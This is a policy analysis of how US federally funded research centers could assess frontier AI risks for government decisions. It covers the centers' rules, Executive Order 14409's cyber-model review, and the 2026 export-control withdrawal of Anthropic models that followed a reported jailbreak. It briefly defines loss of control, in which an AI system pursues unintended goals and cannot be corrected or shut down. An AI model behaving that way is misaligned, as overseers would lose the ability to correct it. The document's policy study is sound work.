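# How federally funded research centers could carry AI risk analysis into government decisions

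## What a federally funded research center is

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a university, a nonprofit or a company runs for a US federal agency under a long-term agreement. The agency, called the sponsor, pays for most of the work and gives the center's staff unusual access to its data and people. In return, the center gives up most of its freedom to compete for other government work. Los Alamos National Laboratory is an FFRDC. The RAND Corporation, known for its Cold War studies of nuclear strategy, runs three for the Defense Department.

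The government now has to judge how dangerous advanced AI systems are. The companies that build these systems know the most about them but stand to lose money if the systems are judged dangerous. University researchers mostly lack that stake, but they rarely see a company's internal records and almost never see classified intelligence. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a natural candidate to advise the government on these dangers, because under federal rules it is meant to combine privileged access with independence.

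### What AI risk analysis covers

Analyzing the risk of an AI system means working out how it could cause serious harm, how likely and how bad that harm would be, what measures would reduce the risk, and what they would cost. Most of the work concerns misuse, loss of control, accidents and theft.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks or planning an attack with a biological weapon. In a loss of control, the system pursues something that its developers and users did not intend, and they cannot reliably correct it or shut it down. Accidents can happen without an attacker or a loss of control, as when a model suggests the wrong dose of a drug, a nurse relies on it, and a patient is hurt. Theft concerns the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's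 safeguards.

These categories overlap (people worry about theft mostly because of what the thief might do next), but they require different evidence. To study misuse, an analyst has to test what the model can do and learn who would want to do it, which is partly a job for intelligence agencies. To study loss of control, the analyst has to examine how the developer trained the model and how the model behaves when it is free to act. Records of failures in service are useful for studying accidents, while the study of theft draws on the developer's security arrangements and what the government knows about foreign spies. Companies therefore hold part of the evidence and the government holds another part, some of it secret.

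### Wartime origins

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service background report (Gallo 2026), traces these centers to the Second World War. The government wanted scientists and engineers for weapons work, but many people believed it was too inflexible an employer to recruit and keep them, whereas contractors could. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began this way, as part of the atomic bomb project.

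Gallo also mistakenly counts Lincoln Laboratory, a defense laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), among the wartime creations. The Defense Department's list, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, and MITRE's primer, *FFRDCs*, both give 1951 as its founding year. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs several of the centers, so it has an interest in their reputation. The wartime radar work that Gallo describes fits Lincoln's forerunner, MIT's Radiation Laboratory.

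According to MITRE, Cold War officials and their scientific advisers still wanted technical advice from people who were outside the civil service and had nothing to sell. MITRE names RAND, which it dates to 1947, as the first FFRDC. The government called these centers "Federal Contract Research Centers" until 1967, when an interagency science council renamed them and set criteria, among them that a center should get at least 70% of its money from the federal government and have a relationship of about five years or more with its sponsor. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969. Some later left the arrangement so they could compete with industry.

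### What each side gets from the contract

A contractor employs the center's staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. This is probably the largest practical advantage for AI work, because people who understand the most capable models can earn far more at the companies that build them than in the civil service. However, a nonprofit contractor may still be unable to match what those companies pay.

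Centers can also lose this flexibility. Gallo reports that in 2013 three think tanks of differing politics jointly complained that Energy Department staff were preapproving and double-checking decisions that laboratory managers should have made themselves. The department had reasons for supervising closely. In 2004, Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. A center that held the weights of a leading AI model would likely face similar supervision, which would slow its work somewhat.

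An agreement between a center and its sponsor runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it repeatedly for up to five years at a time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department center, has worked under the same contract since 1964. A long relationship lets staff learn the sponsor's business well enough to answer hard questions quickly. Federal policy also treats it as a support for objectivity, which is partly right. A center that doesn't have to win a new contract every year is freer to report unwelcome findings, but it still depends on one main customer. That dependence can lead to sponsor capture, in which a center bends its questions, methods or findings toward what its sponsor wants to hear.

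FFRDCs may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for contracts to run an FFRDC, because of their special access to information. A center may see a company's proprietary data while advising an agency on what to buy, and companies would not want to share it if the center could then bid against them. MITRE considers this restriction the sharpest difference between the centers and commercial contractors.

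The bar is meant to prevent an organizational conflict of interest, meaning a stake held by an organization that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. But it does not cover the parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. One division of a parent could in principle sell advice to an AI developer while the parent's FFRDC assesses that developer's model. Preventing this would depend on a separate requirement that the center be free of organizational conflicts of interest.

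Commercial contractors have long argued that the government no longer needs this arrangement for much of its technical work. Gallo cites their trade association, the Professional Services Council, which says that companies do systems engineering at least as well as FFRDCs and that a 2009 law on weapons buying has produced plenty of firms without conflicts of interest. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, agreed in 2016 that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services. It still saw sound reasons to use FFRDCs in many cases, including the need to avoid conflicts of interest and to have access to competitors' confidential information. Those two reasons look stronger for AI than for most fields, because many of the firms with expertise either sell AI systems or build their products on another company's.

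### The acquisition rule

*35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* is the section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, that governs these centers. It allows one only to meet a "special long-term research or development need" that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gives a center more access than a normal contract allows to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. An AI company that sells nothing to the government may not count as a supplier, so this clause alone may not give a center access to its files.

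In exchange, the center has to operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. This duty to disclose does not give Congress or the public a right to the same information.

Before extending an agreement, the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review of whether the need still exists, whether another source could meet it, whether the center's management controls costs, and how well the center has performed, including whether it has stayed objective and independent. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue the agreement. The agency that pays for the center's advice therefore also judges whether the center has stayed independent of it.

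Outside checks on whether centers defer to their sponsors are limited. Gallo describes a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, of how the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers guard against conflicts of interest. GAO found that all five met federal and departmental rules. This is reassuring about outside business interests but offers little evidence about deference to the sponsor. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC program lacked yearly access to information on the centers' performance.

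Gallo, writing in May 2026, cites the rule as 35.017, but by then most agencies were using a rewritten version with new numbers. In 2025, the council that maintains the FAR started posting replacement text for each part, which agencies could adopt as a "deviation" before formal rulemaking. *FAR Part 35* (2025), a copy of the new text from that August, has the FFRDC rules in their own subpart, numbered 35.401 to 35.409. *FAR Part 35 crosswalk*, a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Crowell, shows where each old subsection went. For example, the rules on sponsoring agreements moved from 35.017-1 to 35.403.

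The substance of the rules has barely changed. In the government's posted version, *FAR Overhaul*, section 35.402 restates in plainer English the provisions on special access, objectivity and independence, freedom from conflicts of interest, and full disclosure to the sponsor. Section 35.403 keeps the five-year limit on agreements, and section 35.407 keeps the review before renewal.

On September 18, 2026, the council took a step toward making the rewrite permanent by publishing proposed rules that cover Part 35, with comments due by October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the deviations, and the proposals include no date for final rules. Until a final rule takes effect, someone drafting a sponsoring agreement will find the same duties under two sets of numbers.

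### Three kinds of center

The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs by what they do, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, has adopted the same scheme.

Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy. There are 10, including RAND's Project Air Force, which the Air Force sponsors and DoD dates to 1948. Such a center could compare ways to protect model weights from theft and estimate the cost and effectiveness of each.

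Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify, choose and test complicated systems that other organizations build. Only five exist, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which dates from 1958. In AI, the equivalent work would be writing the tests that a model has to pass before a military command relies on it.

The other 26 are research and development laboratories, such as Lincoln Laboratory. They develop new technology and build prototypes. A laboratory could run an AI model on its own secure computers and try to make it misbehave.

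A serious question about AI will often need more than one type of center. Estimating how much a model would help someone attack a power grid requires experiments, which are laboratory work, while analyzing what the government should do about it is work for a study center. The sponsor then has to get two organizations, possibly under different agencies, to work from the same evidence.

### University centers and the national laboratories

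The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which dates from 1942 and now has the Navy as its primary sponsor, is a university affiliated research center (UARC). MITRE says it used to be an FFRDC. The two arrangements are similar, but only the Defense Department uses UARCs, of which there are 15. Like FFRDCs, they have a long relationship with a sponsor, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. From here on, "research center" covers both.

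According to Gallo, the main differences are that a UARC must belong to a university, must have education as part of its mission, and has more freedom to compete for public and private research contracts. No federal statute defines UARCs, so the Defense Department governs them through its own policies. The extra freedom makes it easier for a UARC to work with an AI company and learn from it, but each such contract could also create a conflict of interest when the government asks the UARC to judge that company's model.

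The difference in supervision is less clear. Gallo, relying on GAO, contrasts UARCs with the Defense Department's FFRDCs, whose primary sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract. But the department says sponsors approve all UARC work as well.

The government typically owns the site and equipment of an Energy Department national laboratory, but a contractor employs the scientists and manages the laboratory under a long-term agreement with the department. That agreement makes the laboratory an FFRDC. The Energy Department has 16 of the 41 centers, more than any other agency. Under the FAR, an industrial firm may operate a center only as a separate unit of the firm, but the Defense Department accepts only nonprofits.

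Twelve agencies sponsor or co-sponsor the 41 centers. The centers spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026). That was 0.34% more than the year before, but about 2.4% less after inflation. The Energy Department supplied 58% of the federal money and the Defense Department 22.6%.

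The federal government paid for 98.4% of the centers' work, and businesses paid for less than 1%. Twelve centers each spent more than $1 billion, and together they accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Sandia ($4.7 billion) and Los Alamos ($4.1 billion) spent the most. None of the twelve is a study and analysis center. Those centers, which specialize in policy advice, spend much less as a group than the centers that build and test things.

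### What a center may do for an official

Federal policy also limits what work a research center can do. A 2011 letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, as described by MITRE, reserves "inherently governmental" work for government employees. It allows FFRDCs and UARCs to do closely associated work, such as feasibility studies, strategy options and drafts of policy documents. A center could therefore estimate how much a new model would help an attacker, set out the government's options and draft the resulting policy, but a government official would decide whether to restrict the model.

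## Find the AI decision the analysis is meant to inform

An official makes the final decision, so a research center needs to know who that official is, what the options are and when the official has to choose. It is much easier to plan a study around "Should the Commerce Department restrict this model before its release next month?" than around "How dangerous are frontier models?" (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) The second is a reasonable research question, but nobody in the government has to answer it by a particular day. With a deadline, analysts know which experiments they have time for. Once they know the options, they can work out how precise the answer has to be. For example, if the official would restrict the model whether it helped attackers a little or a lot, analysts don't need to measure the difference.

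As of late 2026, only a few federal decisions about AI have a named decision-maker, and fewer have a date. Most of these decisions come from one executive order.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Ferren and Nguyen explain in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that he had nearly signed a version in May that gave the government 90 days to review a new model. He withdrew it over concerns that the wait would hurt American companies competing with China. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows up to 30 days.

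Under Section 3, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting White House advisers and the CISA director. Read literally, that provision gives the NSA director power over the threshold but doesn't specify who decides whether each model is covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, interprets it to mean that the director also decides on individual models, which is probably how it works in practice.

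Earlier proposals mostly used a different trigger, the amount of computation used in training. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts. But De Mooy points out that it is a poor guide to danger, because further training that uses little computation can add abilities without taking a model over the threshold. A test of cyber skill measures the danger more directly, but if the threshold is secret, developers can't predict whether their model will trigger a review and outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible. De Mooy would keep the tests secret and publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review.

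The benchmark is also hard to design. Ferren and Nguyen warn that a model may look unremarkable on its own but become a potent weapon once someone connects it to automated tools and real networks. Testers therefore have to give the model the same software a capable attacker would. If officials define covered models too narrowly, dangerous systems will escape review, but too broad a definition will leave the few qualified testers with more models than they can handle.

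A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer could offer less time, such as a week. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. A research center that first heard about the model on day one would have to get its sponsor's approval, set up secure computers, run the tests and write up the results within those 30 days. It could realistically finish in time only if it had the approval and the tests ready beforehand.

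The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners, such as banks and utilities, get the model early so they can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Choosing well requires evidence about the partners, including how securely they would handle the model and how quickly they could fix the weaknesses they found with it.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one in this way without backing from a statute. An NSA finding that a model is covered doesn't by itself allow anyone to block the model's release, so on paper the developer still decides whether to release it.

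All of this concerns cyber capabilities. The order sets up no comparable decision about biological weapons, loss of control or accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from the AI safety concerns of President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A center could produce an excellent study of loss of control that no official has to read.

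According to the same analysis, the order comes with no new money and leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. This is an opening for research centers. The order doesn't mention them, but one proposal would make FFRDCs assessors under it.

### What the government did in practice

The most drastic decision of the summer bypassed this process. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Export controls are the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched for general use three days earlier. But De Mooy writes that the shutdown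 affected every customer who relied on the models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively attributes the action to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By that account, officials had no formal test results and no agreed threshold to go on. They needed a quick estimate of how much the jailbreak would help an attacker who already had other tools. A research center could have provided one if it had been testing the model before the launch, but it could hardly have done so starting from nothing that week.

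The next release to be restricted was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release the models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. The restriction lasted about two weeks. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organizations had access and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The government also hasn't explained when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends.

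The White House said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

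The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. So the government began approving partners the day before OpenAI's announcement, five weeks before it had a final framework. The government also says it derived the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies supply the names and officials choose among them.

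The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Lawfare's analysis reaches a similar view. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the events of June support its argument. A company that refuses a voluntary review now has to consider that it might face an export-control order. An analyst working on a covered model should therefore treat restriction as a real option, even though Section 3 doesn't provide for it.

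### CAISI, the task force and the companies' accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the department is consulted under Section 3 through NIST's director. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI and its predecessor test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with the two companies didn't provide for public transparency about the testing.

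CAISI can tell officials what a model can do, but Section 3 gives it no power to designate or restrict one. The administration has also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models, so its findings may reach fewer people than before (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A research center that wanted to test unreleased models would do well to work with CAISI, which already has the access and relationships.

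On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and consult the public and industry. The announcement included no deadline and no specific decision for the group to make. The group could still be a useful audience because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael's office manages the Defense Department's FFRDC program. Together they could commission a study and give the researchers the classified material they need.

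The week before, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The most important decision here is probably the choice of auditor, which the companies make. An FFRDC would be an awkward fit because it works almost entirely for the government and may later have to judge the same company for the government.

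Agencies also have to decide which models to use themselves. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it calls for national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff while ensuring that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Systems engineering centers already do similar work when they advise agencies on what to buy. The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, among others, to work with industry on securing data centers and AI technology, so these agencies are an official audience for studies of theft.

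### Bills that would create new decisions

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from that draft. Under the bill, developers would have to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with requirements that vary by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

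The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would do more for research centers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would have the secretary of energy set up a program to test the most advanced AI systems, including for loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Much of the testing would probably go to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one.

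That month senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Someone would then have to judge which precautions are reasonable, and study and analysis centers do the relevant work of comparing precautions by cost and effect. By September 29 the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

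If a bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. A sponsor shouldn't build a work program around one of these bills yet, but could reasonably pay for a small study of what the Energy Department would need to run such a program, because the bill or a similar one may well return.

### A warning from the companies

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer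 US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The NSA was probably acting on what the companies had told it, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

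Section 3 fits this case badly. The government can limit who uses a dangerous model, but the danger here is mathematics that anyone who obtains it can use without the model. The government also learned about the danger because two companies chose to report it, and they had good reason to, since they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else. A company would have much less reason to volunteer a finding that could keep its next product off the market, so officials shouldn't count on hearing about every risk this way.

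A research center could still help officials decide which systems to convert first after the disclosure and how much disruption to accept for the sake of speed. To do so, it would need to know which algorithms are weak and how costly an attack would be. The companies have restricted access to the findings, so the center would need the government or the companies to share them.

### Decisions open in December 2026

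The table covers existing decisions and two that Congress could create. "None" in the last column means the published rules assign research centers no role, though an agency could still give a center the work under an existing agreement.

| Decision | Who decides | Time available | Evidence needed | Formal part for a research center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director, after consultation | First due August 1, 2026; no public schedule for updates | How well benchmark scores predict real attacks | None |
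| Whether a particular model is covered | Probably the NSA director | No public limit | Tests of the model with an attacker's tools | None |
| Which partners get a covered model early | Developer and government together | Before release to partners; no published timetable | Partners' security and their ability to fix flaws | None |
| Whether to restrict a model through export controls | Commerce Department | No set period; three days after launch in the case of Fable 5 | How much the model adds to what attackers can already do | None |
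| Whether a national security agency should adopt a model | The agency | Its own purchasing schedule | Reliability and control in the intended use | None specific to AI, but centers already advise on purchases |
| How fast to replace weakened cryptography | NSA for the most sensitive networks; other operators for their own | Earlier federal plans set dates from 2027 to 2035; the NSA now urges a faster switch | Which algorithms are weak, the cost of an attack and the cost of switching | None |
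| Whether a developer has met its duties under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not yet settled | Depends on enactment | Audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk | Not yet settled |
| How to oversee advanced systems after testing them under the Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Congress, advised by the energy secretary | Depends on enactment | Tests for loss of control and misuse | Not guaranteed; national laboratories are likely candidates |

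## Choose an existing center or create a new one

The published rules give research centers no part in most of the decisions open in December 2026, so an agency that wants independent analysis has to arrange it. It can give the work to an existing center, create a new FFRDC, expand one of its own offices or rely on private evaluators. The choice depends largely on how soon the agency needs an answer, because an existing center can probably start within months, while a new one takes about a year and a half to set up.

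### Give the work to an existing center

Mingyan Liu proposed a way to do this in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would designate qualified FFRDCs to assess the standards, and NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

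Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they are large by the standards of AI testing. Even the smallest, the IDA center, spent $85 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024, according to Gallo, while CAISI gets $10 million a year.

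Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the program in which outside assessors check the security of a cloud service before an agency authorizes it. The added review would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

Liu also argues that the centers would be impartial. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. This is a good answer to concerns about the companies' influence, but it does little about sponsors' influence over the centers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four centers, and the NSA directly sponsors the IDA center. That center probably has the right mathematicians and clearances to find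 errors in the NSA's work, but it also has the most to lose by reporting them. The other three would be safer choices, especially if they sent their findings to the Treasury and CISA at the same time as the NSA.

Officials adopting the plan would have to decide whether the centers check only the standard or individual models too. A center could spend several months on the standard without delaying any products, but it would have to check each model within a review of 30 days or less. Officials would also need a rule for what happens when a center and the NSA disagree.

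Staff time may be a tighter constraint than money. Congress sets a yearly ceiling on the staff-years of technical work that Defense Department FFRDCs may do for the department, and the department divides that total among the centers. Gallo explains that the ceiling is meant to make officials put their most important needs first and keep the centers to suitable work. But in 2018 department officials told GAO that demand was far above the limit and that they were putting work off to later years, so an AI assessment for the NSA would have to displace other work.

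The ceiling doesn't apply to work for other agencies. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, so if one of them ordered and paid for the assessment, the hours shouldn't count toward the ceiling. This would also put some distance between the center and the NSA. The center's Defense Department sponsor would still have to approve the work, which would have to fit the center's stated mission.

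The ceiling doesn't cover the Energy Department's national laboratories either. They have some of the government's largest computers and many staff with clearances for nuclear secrets, but they are closer to the AI companies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a formal push for the laboratories to collaborate with frontier AI companies. A laboratory that relies on a company's models for its own research has a reason not to upset that company.

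### What the Pentagon's 2026 review found

On June 24, 2026, the Pentagon published its Defense Research Enterprise Review, a study of its own laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary whose office supervises these organizations, led the review. Over 90 days, his team collected more than 200 data submissions and visited 30 of almost 90 sites. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026), the team visited 30% of the FFRDCs, which works out to three of the department's ten.

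The worst findings concern the department's in-house laboratories. A group of laboratories with special legal status lost about 14% of its staff through a hiring freeze, a lapse in federal funding and a resignation program. The reviewers called much of the loss "indiscriminate". FFRDC staff work for contractors, so the freeze and the resignation program didn't apply to them directly. The services' laboratory buildings average more than 45 years old. Some lack the stable electricity or network capacity that AI work requires, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026).

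Old buildings are also a problem at some FFRDCs. Gallo cites a 2024 White House report that put the average age of the Energy Department's national laboratories at 46 years and rated nearly 40% of the department's facilities substandard or inadequate.

The review's findings on the whole research system, including FFRDCs, are milder. Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026) mentions slow hiring and a security clearance backlog. The backlog matters for AI because a center can't put a newly hired specialist on classified work until the clearance comes through. The reviewers also found that different organizations described the same technical field as "Human-Machine Teaming" or "AI Agent Development", so a sponsor has to look at the work itself, not just project titles, to tell which center has the right experience.

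Bennet (2026), in *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform*, reports a recommendation for better communication among the in-house laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. The reviewers saw no case for merging or closing institutions, because most of the overlap between them comes from the needs of different missions. This is mildly reassuring for anyone planning to use an existing center, but three site visits are weak evidence of how well ten centers would test a frontier model.

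### Can a center judge what it helped build?

A sponsor should find out whether a center helped build what it would be judging. For example, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed the Air Force's SAGE air-defense system in the 1950s. SAGE sent radar data to large computers, which tracked approaching bombers and helped operators guide fighters toward them. MIT didn't want the laboratory to take on years of engineering work at sites around the country, so a new nonprofit, MITRE, took over that work in 1958. Much of MITRE's first staff came from the Lincoln division that had worked on SAGE's computers.

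These engineers were well qualified to judge whether the parts of SAGE worked together. They knew the design, and MITRE lost nothing by finding fault with equipment that companies such as IBM built. They were less able to judge whether the Air Force should still want SAGE at all. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. SAGE could not stop such missiles, and they could destroy its main computer centers, which stood above ground. But MITRE existed to engineer SAGE, so concluding that the money would be better spent elsewhere would have threatened its reason for being.

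People still disagree about how good the system was. Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, doubted in *The Closed World* (1996) that it would have worked in a real attack. Defenders point out that engineers learned from it how to run computers in real time, and the Air Force kept parts of it in service until the early 1980s.

MITRE (2025) attributes its objectivity to its lack of commercial conflicts of interest. That is an advantage over a company with products to sell, but MITRE had no product to sell in 1958 either, and it still had a stake in SAGE. The people who wrote the tests for the NSA's benchmark should explain them and help fix them, but someone else should judge whether the scores predict real attacks.

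Separate contracts don't guarantee an independent check. MITRE runs six FFRDCs, including one each for the Defense Department, the Treasury, Homeland Security (CISA's parent department) and NIST, all of which have roles in Section 3 of the order. If one MITRE center helped write the benchmark and another checked it, MITRE employees would be reviewing their colleagues' work.

### Create a new FFRDC

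The Defense Department can't create a new federally funded research center because, according to Gallo, Congress has barred it from doing so in every year's defense appropriations since 1993. The bar doesn't cover other agencies. It also appears to leave the department free to approve a new university affiliated research center (UARC), though approval requires a review of the need and a competition.

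Any other agency first has to show that existing sources can't meet the need effectively. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work, cost controls, a clearly defined mission and reasonably steady funding. It has to publish at least three notices over 90 days and invite comments. The White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy also has to review the plan.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which the Federation of American Scientists published after the July 2025 AI Action Plan, applies this test to a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and advise on standards and export controls. The federation suggests two sizes, the smaller of which would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as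 the cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE runs for NIST. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

Computing would cost at least a few million dollars a year. The laboratory could avoid the far greater cost of training a frontier model by experimenting on existing models, though it would need the developers' cooperation to work with the most capable ones.

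Pay is one of the federation's main arguments for an FFRDC. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Even an FFRDC probably couldn't match those salaries. The federation hopes researchers will accept lower pay for interesting problems and the freedom to publish, as some did when they left companies for universities. That hope may be optimistic at Commerce, where CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on models.

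The legal test may be harder to pass than the federation suggests. The federation expects CAISI to supply the expertise to judge the laboratory's work, but CAISI is small and has been losing staff. Commerce would have to argue that it has too little expertise to do the work itself but enough to supervise it. Both claims can be true, but the second becomes harder to support as more people leave CAISI.

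The federation also has to show that existing centers are inadequate. It says the Software Engineering Institute's AI work serves defense needs and isn't the comprehensive testing of frontier models that NIST requires. Liu names the same institute as a qualified assessor. The two proposals don't strictly contradict each other, because they involve different tasks. But if the institute did well at assessing the NSA's standards, Commerce would find it harder to argue that no existing center could do NIST's testing.

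#### What happens to the models in 18 months

The federation estimates that recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to establish after the first announcement. NIST's cybersecurity center, for example, took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the signed contract in September 2014. Commerce would also first need time to get the money from Congress. Reopening an existing center to competition isn't much quicker. Gallo reports that the Energy Department estimated that this takes about 18 months of staff time and costs each bidder $3 million to $5 million.

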